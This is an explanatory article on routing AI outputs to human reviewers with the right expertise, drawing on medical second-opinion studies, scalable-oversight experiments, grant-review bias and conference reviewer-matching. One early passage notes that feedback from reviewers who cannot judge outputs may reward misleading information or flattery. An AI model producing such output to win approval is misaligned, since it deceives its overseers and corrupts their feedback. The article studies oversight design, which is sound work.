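# Matching Reviewer Expertise to the Question When People Oversee AI

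## What a review pipeline does and where expertise enters

In human review of AI output, a person judges whether what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a piece of software, is correct or acceptable. Because AI systems now answer questions in every field and each reviewer knows only a few, an organisation that relies on review has to get each output to someone who can judge it, and has to notice when it has failed to do so. Journal editors choosing referees, family doctors referring patients to specialists and insurers checking requests for treatment have worked on versions of this problem for decades.

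The reviewer is the person who judges an output. The router, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, determines which reviewer, if any, sees the output. Misrouting means sending an output to one reviewer when another who was better able to judge it was available, or to no reviewer when one was needed.

### From output to verdict

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a reduced dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. It supports the recommendation with a statistical argument: in the records of several thousand similar patients, those on the reduced dose bled less and had no more strokes. The router, here a simple rule, sends the recommendation to a clinical pharmacist because it names a drug. The pharmacist checks the kidney tests, the patient's other medicines and the dosing guideline, finds nothing wrong, and accepts the recommendation.

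The pharmacist may never have asked why some patients in the records got the reduced dose. If their doctors chose it for people who were less likely to bleed anyway, the comparison can't show whether the reduced dose prevents bleeding. A statistician would raise that almost at once but might overlook a dose that any pharmacist would know is wrong for this drug.

The verdict may determine whether the output is released, and so whether the dose reaches the ward. It may be used in an evaluation, where someone counts verdicts to decide whether the system is good enough to use. Developers may also train on it, adjusting the model to produce more of what reviewers approved. A wrong verdict at release harms one patient, but in training the same mistake can shape many later answers. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that when people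 can no longer evaluate outputs reliably, their feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading information or flattery.

Reviewing finished work is only part of how people oversee AI systems. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at a single company, and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the AI and watched it run. When reviewing finished code, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves effort, but it makes the review only as reliable as the tests, regardless of the reviewer's expertise.

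### Whether to look, whom to ask, and what to do when that person cannot judge

One working pipeline is a pilot in Utah, where since January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

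Most of the protocol concerns whether a person reviews a renewal at all. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The system also passes a case to a physician when it detects conflicting information or too much clinical complexity, and a pharmacist or the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

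Reviews become less frequent because checking everything takes a lot of time, and people do it badly under pressure. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. But when only some outputs are selected for review, reviewers can't act on the ones they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that appointing competent reviewers is not enough if they are sent the wrong outputs to review.

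The Utah protocol is much less specific about who reviews a request, requiring only a licensed physician. Its list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including glaucoma drops, contraceptives, antidepressants, treatments for Parkinson's disease and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Family doctors routinely renew most of these, so one broad qualification may be enough for most requests. It is less clearly enough for flecainide, and the protocol has no rule for sending such cases to a cardiologist.

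When a reviewer cannot settle a case, a second reviewer can look at it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives the example of a confirmatory lab result. A second physician then reviewed the request for information and in most cases disagreed that it was necessary. Agreement rises to 97% if a case counts as approved when either physician found the renewal appropriate.

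A reviewer who is missing a lab result needs more information, but one who lacks the knowledge to interpret it needs to hand the case to someone else, and a second physician with the same training may be no better able to judge it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include such handovers in the general framework they present in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Reviewers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they flag risks they cannot deal with themselves to another layer, for instance from the operator to the developers. In their account, an organisation has to assign people to these roles explicitly.

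None of these decisions is settled in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running AI systems in production, lists open questions about when to bring in a person, which cases to review first, who should review them and how to resolve disagreements. It also notes that technical teams tend to judge correctness by statistical performance across a whole population, while people from the business or the field ask whether an individual result crosses a threshold that matters. In the dosing example, the statistician and the pharmacist could therefore disagree even if neither had made a mistake.

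### What counts as expertise

For routing, a reviewer's expertise is the probability that they give a correct verdict on a particular item. The definition deliberately covers only one reviewer and one item, so the same pharmacist can have high expertise on a dose and low expertise on the regression behind it. The probability also depends on working conditions, such as whether the reviewer has fifteen seconds or half an hour.

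Good review usually depends most on knowledge of the subject, but other factors matter too. Faas and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which an effective reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (such as not being exhausted) and the right motivation. People who don't specialise in the field can also catch some errors. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, such as doctors or judges, from people trained to detect AI failures. For a hospital, it proposes that medical professionals evaluate individual outputs while someone else monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate.

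Credentials are coarse evidence of expertise in this sense. A medical licence certifies minimum competence across the whole of medicine, but it is weak evidence of how likely its holder is to judge one unusual prescription correctly.

Seniority can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma diagnosis, found that how difficult participants thought a lesion was mattered more for accuracy than how experienced they were. On cases where they felt highly confident, four groups with very different experience all scored between 75.9% and 79.9%.

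Confidence tracked accuracy in that study, but in others it tracks accuracy poorly, especially on difficult cases, where routing depends on it most. The medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* scored 0.65 on easy cases and 0.40 on difficult ones, while their average confidence fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on the easy cases and 2% on the difficult ones, and giving the interns feedback did not help on the difficult ones. Dentists and dental students show the same pattern in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. On the case they answered best, about 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the case they answered worst, 35% were right and average confidence was still 6.3.

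*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, offers the explanation that doctors need the same knowledge to make a correct diagnosis as to recognise a wrong one. If that holds generally, a pipeline cannot count on mismatched reviewers to hand cases back, because those who most need to do so are the least likely to realise it.

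Expertise is also hard to measure, and Utah has mostly measured agreement instead. Slides prepared for its medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations as often as they agree with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but two generalists who share a blind spot can agree and both be wrong. A status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the reported disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk", by Doctronic's own analysis.

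Average accuracy can also overstate a reviewer's skill. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, someone who approves every output will give the correct verdict 90% of the time but catch no errors. It therefore helps to estimate a reviewer's accuracy separately on correct and faulty outputs.

### The basic formula

Once each reviewer has a probability of being right, the quality of the whole pipeline follows from the law of total probability:

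P(correct verdict) = Σⱼ P(routed to reviewer j) × P(j judges correctly)

The sum runs over all reviewers, which can include "no reviewer." In that case the output stays unchanged, so the chance that it is correct is the chance that the AI was right.

A pipeline might have two kinds of reviewer. Matched reviewers, who know the item's field, are right 90% of the time. Mismatched reviewers are right 60% of the time, which on a yes-or-no question is not much better than guessing. If the router finds a matched reviewer 80% of the time, the pipeline is right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84). The table shows how this result changes when one of the numbers changes.

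| Router finds a match | Matched reviewers right | Mismatched reviewers right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% |

So a better router can improve overall accuracy as much as better experts can, though here the router improved by 15 points and the matched reviewers by only 5. Each point of router accuracy adds 0.3 points to the total (the gap between 90% and 60%), while each point of matched-reviewer accuracy adds 0.8 (the share of cases those reviewers see). The case for working on the router therefore depends on 15 points of routing accuracy being easier to gain than 5 points of expert accuracy, which is plausible where the experts are already good and the routing is crude.

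Better routing helps more when the accuracy gap between matched and mismatched reviewers is larger. If mismatched reviewers were right 85% of the time instead of 60%, the same improvement in the router would add less than one percentage point. Handing cases on can also raise accuracy. If mismatched reviewers passed half of their cases to matched reviewers, regardless of whether they would have got them right, overall accuracy would rise from the original 84% to 87% with no change to the router.

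Jain and colleagues tested a combination of AI and human review on 1,918 AI-written sentences, each either accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people recruited online was right on 80.6%. Their router accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the people's. That sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The totals imply that the AI was right on about 92.3% of the sentences it kept. The formula gives 0.854 × 92.3% + 0.146 × 71.3%, or 89.3%, which matches the figure they report for the combination and is better than either the AI or the people alone.

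Each reviewer's accuracy in the formula has to be their accuracy on the items they receive. Someone who used the overall averages, 87.7% for the AI and 80.6% for the people, would predict 86.7% and wrongly conclude that bringing in people lowers accuracy. The router in this experiment decided only whether people reviewed an item, not which people. The researchers had screened the reviewers for general competence but had not tested their skill at checking facts.

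### Scalable oversight, and why the field matters

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems when human judgment is scarce or outmatched. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) trace two definitions of the term in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean using limited human oversight effectively in training, and in 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The best-known proposals include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, and recursive oversight, which splits a hard judgment into easier ones. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. They also expect the volume of AI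 output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, besides the obstacle of speed, an AI agent may work outside the reviewer's expertise. A brilliant statistician who knows no pharmacology would be a weak judge of a drug dose even if the AI were mediocre. Discussions of scalable oversight often leave this out, describing the human judge only as weaker or stronger than the AI.

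Suppose a pipeline receives equal numbers of drug and statistics questions and has two reviewers. One is right 90% of the time on drugs and 60% on statistics, and the other is the reverse. Both average 75%, so a test of general ability would rank them equal. Assigning questions at random yields 75% correct verdicts, while giving each question to the reviewer who is stronger in its field yields 90%. If instead one reviewer is right 85% of the time in both fields and the other 65%, matching by field gains nothing, and the router should send the better reviewer as many questions as that person has time for. How much effort to put into routing depends on which pair real reviewers more closely resemble.

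## How much a reviewer's field changes the verdict

Assigning reviewers by field helps only if people inside and outside a field judge the same item differently. Medicine has good measurements of this, because hospitals often ask a specialist to review a case another doctor has already judged, and later tests sometimes show which doctor was right.

### Specialists and generalists on the same cases

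*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) compared 113 general pathologists with 74 dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in diagnosing skin samples. Each participant read 48 slides from a pool of 240 and sorted them into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. The general pathologists disagreed with the reference class 52.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the dermatopathologists. Both rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many borderline lesions.

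| Reference diagnosis | General pathologists wrong | Dermatopathologists wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 67.1% | 48.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 66.2% | 43.5% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 29.4% | 25.7% |

The specialists did better than the general pathologists by almost 23 percentage points on thin melanomas and by under 4 points on thicker ones. The general pathologists did slightly better on harmless moles, though that difference could be chance. By the formula in the previous section, sending specialists 95% of the slides instead of 80% would raise the share of correct diagnoses by about 1.8 percentage points over the whole set, with gains of 3.4 points on thin melanomas and about half a point on thicker ones.

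Years of experience don't explain the dermatopathologists' advantage, since 42% of the general pathologists had been interpreting such lesions for at least 20 years, compared with 12% of the dermatopathologists. But these lesions made up at least a tenth of the caseload for 95% of the dermatopathologists and only 34% of the general pathologists, so the advantage could come from training, regular practice, or both.

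Piepkorn and colleagues also combined the independent readings to simulate second opinions, with a third reading whenever the first two disagreed. When all the readers were general pathologists, the error rate fell only from 52.8% to 50.1%, still well above the rate for one dermatopathologist working alone. When a general pathologist read first and dermatopathologists gave the second and third readings, it fell to 40.7%, about the same as for one dermatopathologist.

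How often a specialist's second look changes anything depends heavily on which cases the specialist sees. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, specialists re-read scans of patients with head and neck cancer. They changed the cancer's stage in 56% of cases and the treatment in 38%. Among patients who had surgery, pathology confirmed the second opinion 93% of the time. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, found a far smaller effect in 600 patients with bladder cancer whose scans Dutch experts had routinely re-read. The second reading changed the stage in a way that mattered in 5.5% of patients and the recommended treatment in 3.7%.

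Lijnen and colleagues suggest that many earlier studies found larger effects because doctors had requested the reviews for complex cases. Nuclear medicine training is also fairly uniform in the Netherlands, so the first readers were probably closer in skill to the second readers than general pathologists are to dermatopathologists. The second readers could also see the first report, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Even so, the disagreement rate was higher, at 10%, when the first report suggested that the cancer had reached nearby lymph nodes but had not spread further.

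When a specialist gives a second reading and disagrees with the first reader, the specialist seems to be right about four times in five. Lijnen and colleagues found later evidence for 25 of the 33 patients whose stage had changed, and it supported the second reader in 20. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites an earlier analysis of 7,465 brain and spine imaging studies, in which 7.7% had clinically important discrepancies and the second opinion was more accurate in 84%. These figures leave out cases where both readers made the same mistake.

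Sometimes the field makes little difference. In one comparison included in the systematic review *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, chest specialists and other radiologists had the same overall rate of incorrect diagnoses on chest X-rays, although the non-specialists made more mistakes that looked obvious afterwards. Subject knowledge may also matter less when the question is not about the subject. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts correctly told AI-written from human-written essays in 72% of rounds and humanities experts in 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 69 rounds.

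### Non-experts working with a model

A hospital can usually find a specialist for the second reading, but scalable oversight also has to cover questions that no person is expert enough to judge. It is hard to test whether oversight works on these questions because nobody can judge the answers.

Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts, who can't do the task reliably alone, try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. If the non-experts find methods that consistently pass this test, the same methods may also work on questions where there is no expert to ask.

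*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version with two tasks. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects, or questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult. Five people worked on each task, with and without an AI chatbot that was often wrong. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts, and showed participants the correct answer after each question. They excluded the top scorer in each group because that person had done better alone than the model had, and so hardly counted as a non-expert.

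| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model alone by about ten points on both tasks but remained well short of the expert estimates. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy. The group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of these questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

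Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to find the source of the improvement. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. They did best when they didn't consult it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from a simple strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. The message counts alone can't establish this, since a hard question could lead to both a long conversation and a wrong answer.

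By a rough calculation, the strategy would have been enough. The questions had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone might have known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57). The model also scored 57.2% with simple prompting. If people had kept the answers they knew and copied the model's on the rest, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. This assumes that the model did as well on the questions people didn't know as on the others, which is probably generous, so careful questioning may still have contributed something.

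A person who defers in this way raises the score but catches none of the model's errors outside their knowledge. As models improve, the person knows better on fewer questions.

Recchia and colleagues then tried two-option questions that few participants could have answered alone. The model, an early version of ChatGPT, was right 75% of the time by itself, and the people who chatted with it were right 69%. Others also read the model's arguments for both answers, a one-round form of debate. They scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score alone.

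### Can an outsider look it up?

Reviewers outside their field might make up for their lack of expertise with time and a search engine. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate and then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

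Participants without the list were right 74% of the time, and those with it 73%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done at least as well as either group.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. It still had some value, because people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One participant, who had accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

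Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the reviewer would probably have found one in a wrong answer. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and a specialist would spot 80% of its wrong answers without raising false alarms. If the specialist finds no error in an answer, the probability that it is right rises to 94%, compared with 77% if the reviewer would spot only 10% of wrong answers. The participants were mostly like the second reviewer but reacted as if they were closer to the specialist. Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, in which people who initially expected the AI to be right treated support for any part of its answer as a reason to trust the conclusion.

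Better directions might have helped, but experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 wrote for the 12 items it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Knowing what to look up is a large part of knowing a field, and extra time does little for a reviewer without that knowledge.

The experiment had no comparison group of lawyers, surgeons or Lojban speakers, so it can't show how many more errors they would have caught. Participants who reported medical or legal experience did no better overall, but this is weak evidence because the analysis pooled all the questions. Questions about Lojban, for example, could have masked a nurse's advantage on questions about surgery.

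### What closeness costs

People who know a field well also have preferences within it. A researcher may think their own specialty deserves more money, or that one method is better than its rivals. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) used grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to work out how to separate such preferences from experts' better information.

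A better-informed reviewer can tell strong applications from weak ones, which helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones. A biased reviewer changes the chances of every application in their area, whatever its quality. In Li's model, an impartial reviewer recommends a grant when

expected quality > U

where U is what the committee would gain by turning the application down and using the money elsewhere. A reviewer with a bias of B towards their own area recommends it when

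expected quality > U − B

Expertise makes a reviewer's estimate more accurate, while bias lowers the reviewer's threshold for recommending. If the bias is too large, the committee learns nothing useful from the recommendation and should ignore the reviewer.

Li applied this to almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured the quality of applications, including rejected ones, by citations to related papers that the applicants published too soon for the grant to have influenced them. Close reviewers might cite better scientists, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

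Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Close reviewers favoured work in their own area, but they were also better at judging its quality. Li estimated that treating close applicants like strangers would lower the quality of funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives a figure of around 3%. In the article itself, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

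Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that closeness had the opposite effect on scores. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease to 142 researchers at a US medical school, who each reviewed about 15 proposals without knowing who had written them. They measured closeness with a kind of affinity score, which compared each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications.

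Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Scores fell steadily as expertise got closer, and the pattern was much the same for junior and senior reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to experts noticing more about an idea, mostly problems once they look beyond its obvious merits. They argue that the pattern doesn't look like self-interest, which should be strongest towards direct competitors. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

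The two results are less contradictory than they look. NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed them openly, so they could favour people as well as subjects. Citing someone's work may also show respect for them, which sharing keywords with a proposal does not. But Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals were, so they could not test whether the stricter reviewers were more accurate.

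The pathology study did have a reference diagnosis, and its results suggest that strictness can be justified. General pathologists put lesions in too mild a class 46.7% of the time and dermatopathologists 34.0%, while both put them in too severe a class about 6% of the time. Most of the additional problems the specialists saw were real by the reference standard. However, some of their advantage may come from sharing conventions with the three pathologists who set that standard.

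### Favouring a school of thought

One source of bias largely disappears when people review AI output, because a model is not a colleague who might return a favour or a competitor for the same grant. Reviewers still have preferences about the work itself. Li quotes a reviewer's description of how a neurotoxicology specialist might think: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." This preference doesn't depend on who wrote the application, so it could apply equally to a research plan written by an AI system.

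The risk depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Personal taste has little effect on judging whether a drug dose exceeds the safe limit, but it matters more in judging whether a statistical analysis is acceptable. Competent statisticians disagree about methods, and someone who distrusts one method may reject sound work that uses it. If developers train a model on that reviewer's verdicts, the model may learn to avoid the method altogether. This is an inference from grant review, since neither Li nor Boudreau and colleagues studied AI output.

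Li's distinction also suggests that someone running a review pipeline could check for the problem by giving reviewers outputs of known quality that use different methods. A well-informed reviewer would approve many more of the correct outputs than the faulty ones, while a reviewer who favours one method would approve more of the outputs that use it, whether correct or faulty.

The strictness Boudreau and colleagues found probably applies more directly to AI oversight, because it comes from what experts notice rather than their relationship with an author. If so, scores from close and distant reviewers are not comparable. If two equally good AI systems answer chemistry questions, and chemists score one system while biologists score the other, the system the chemists scored may look worse. A developer could avoid this by having the same mix of reviewers score both systems, or by estimating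 each reviewer's usual strictness and adjusting for it.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that close and distant reviewers alike gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined subjects in ways rarely seen in the literature. They suspect that experts misread ideas that don't fit what they already know, although they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If the same happens with AI output, choosing a closer expert would not solve the problem, and reviewers would be most likely to underrate answers that are correct but unfamiliar.

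### When the matched expert is wrong

Even a well-matched expert can have a high error rate. When dermatopathologists gave every reading in the simulated second opinions, the final diagnosis still differed from the reference 36.7% of the time. Accuracy also varies widely among people with the same specialty. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists with different levels of experience correctly identified 67%, 53% and 45% of the 335 confirmed errors in 300 radiology reports, while an AI model, Qwen3, identified 96%. The difference between the best and worst radiologist was larger than the overall difference between dermatopathologists and general pathologists, so a router that uses only a reviewer's specialty leaves out much of what determines the verdict.

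Experts can be wrong even about questions they wrote themselves. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. The problems were so specialised that the researchers doubted any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The strongest AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to get several wrong. Consulting the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with the agent's answer, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

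The better a model becomes, the more often its disagreements with an expert will be due to the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on just under 12% of questions, and the model will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. A pipeline that always treats the expert's answer as correct would record every disagreement as a model error, and a developer who trained on those verdicts would teach the model the expert's mistakes.

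Chandra and colleagues could settle the disagreements because the specialists were willing to recheck their own work. Few other people could have rechecked it. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

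## Estimating who is competent to judge an item

A router has to choose a reviewer before anyone knows who would have judged the item correctly, so it needs an estimate of each reviewer's competence. Organisers of computer science conferences have worked on this more than most because they have so many submissions to assign. A major AI conference can attract over ten thousand, each of which typically goes to three to five reviewers (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024, *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?*). Many organisers rely on affinity scores, which estimate how well a reviewer's expertise fits a submission, usually by comparing its text with the reviewer's publications.

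### How a conference computes an affinity score

Charlin and Zemel (2013), in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, describe a system they first built for a machine-learning conference in 2010, which other large conferences then adopted. It builds a profile of each reviewer by joining their past papers into one long document. It then scores each submission by how often the reviewer's own writing uses the same words:

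score = Σ log f(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the submission, and f(w) is the share of the reviewer's past writing made up of that word. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single word the reviewer had never used would make the whole score minus infinity. To prevent this, the system blends f(w) with the word's frequency across everyone's papers.

Later studies that test "the Toronto system" usually test an open-source imitation that weights words by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

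weight of a word in a document = (times it appears there) × log(all documents ÷ documents containing it)

In a collection of 1,000 papers, "model" might appear in 900 and "anticoagulant" in 10. One use of "anticoagulant" then counts about 44 times as much as one use of "model". The affinity score is the cosine of the angle between the profile's list of word weights and the submission's. It is 1 if the two use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

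TF-IDF treats "anticoagulant" and "blood thinner" as unrelated. Embeddings avoid this problem because a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers, learned similarity from citations between papers. OpenReview, a platform that runs reviewing for many AI conferences, creates matches using affinity scores between 0 and 1, according to its page *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*. Its guide for large conferences, *Computing affinity scores and conflicts for large venues*, gives an example that combines a newer version of SPECTER with a similar model called SciNCL.

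Besides using text, Charlin and Zemel asked reviewers to rate their own expertise on particular submissions. They distinguish these ratings from the more usual "bids", in which reviewers say what they would like to read. No reviewer can rate a thousand papers, so the system first assigned papers provisionally, and reviewers rated their expertise on those. A reviewer who reports knowing nothing about one of these papers prevents a bad assignment. The system then used these answers to predict the missing ratings, with a typical error only 7–10% smaller than from guessing the same rating every time.

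### Pooling over several papers

An embedding model usually compares the submission with each of a reviewer's papers separately, which produces several similarity scores per reviewer. The system has to combine these into one score, and the method it uses can change who gets the submission.

*RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who specialises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents before answering, but who once co-authored a paper on graph learning. Suppose a graph-learning submission arrives, and the similarities are as follows.

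| Reviewer | Similarity of each past paper | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval specialist | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Graph specialist | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Pooling by maximum assigns the submission to the retrieval specialist because of one paper, to which that person may have contributed very little. Pooling by mean gets this case right but penalises people who work in more than one field. A researcher with three graph papers at 0.9 and seven papers on something else at 0.1 has a mean of 0.34, slightly below the retrieval specialist's.

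In practice the second problem may be more common. When Liu and colleagues compared pooling methods, the maximum usually did about as well as the mean or better. With the best SPECTER2 variant, for instance, the maximum ordered 75.2% of pairs correctly and the mean 72.7%. Their own method, RATE, avoids pooling. A language model extracts keywords from each of the reviewer's papers, and the system joins the keywords into a single description and embeds it. The system keeps repeated keywords, so a topic the reviewer often writes about counts for more, and a stray paper adds only a few words to a long list.

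### How often the scores are wrong

Charlin and Zemel could not directly measure how good their assignments were, because nobody knew the ideal assignment. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tried to provide a standard for comparison. They collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who recalled papers they had read in the past year and rated their own expertise in reviewing each one. The scale ran from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5, for someone with the background to evaluate every aspect. The participants had read the papers, so they were in a better position to judge their expertise than a reviewer who has skimmed an abstract.

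The researchers then checked whether each algorithm put a participant's papers in the right order. Their ranking loss penalises a mistake more when the difference in expertise is larger:

loss = (sum of rating gaps over wrongly ordered pairs) ÷ (sum of rating gaps over all pairs)

Suppose someone rates papers A, B and C at 5, 4 and 1.5. The gaps are 1 between A and B, 3.5 between A and C, and 2.5 between B and C, which add up to 7. An algorithm that only swaps A and B has a loss of 1/7, or 0.14, while one that only swaps B and C has a loss of 2.5/7, or 0.36. A tie counts as half the gap, so an algorithm that gives every paper the same score has a loss of 0.5.

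Stelmakh and colleagues also looked separately at easy pairs, where the participant rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2, and hard pairs, where the participant rated both papers at least 4 but not equally.

| Algorithm | Ranking loss | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, titles and abstracts | 0.28 | 20% | 38% |
| TF-IDF, full text | 0.24 | 16% | 36% |
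| ELMo (general-purpose embeddings) | 0.34 | 30% | 43% |
| ACL (trained on computational linguistics) | 0.30 | 22% | 38% |
| SPECTER | 0.27 | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR (several embeddings per paper) | 0.24 | 12% | 40% |

Even the best algorithm got 12% of the easy pairs wrong, ranking a paper the person felt unqualified to review above one they knew well. On the hard pairs, every algorithm was closer to guessing than to being reliably right. The sample was small, and about 40% of the participants came from one university, so the differences between the better algorithms may not be real. Still, word counting with full texts did as well as the best neural method, which could only use titles and abstracts. In the journal version, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2025) report that full-text TF-IDF also matched the newer SPECTER2, and that off-the-shelf language models did worse than the specialised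 algorithms.

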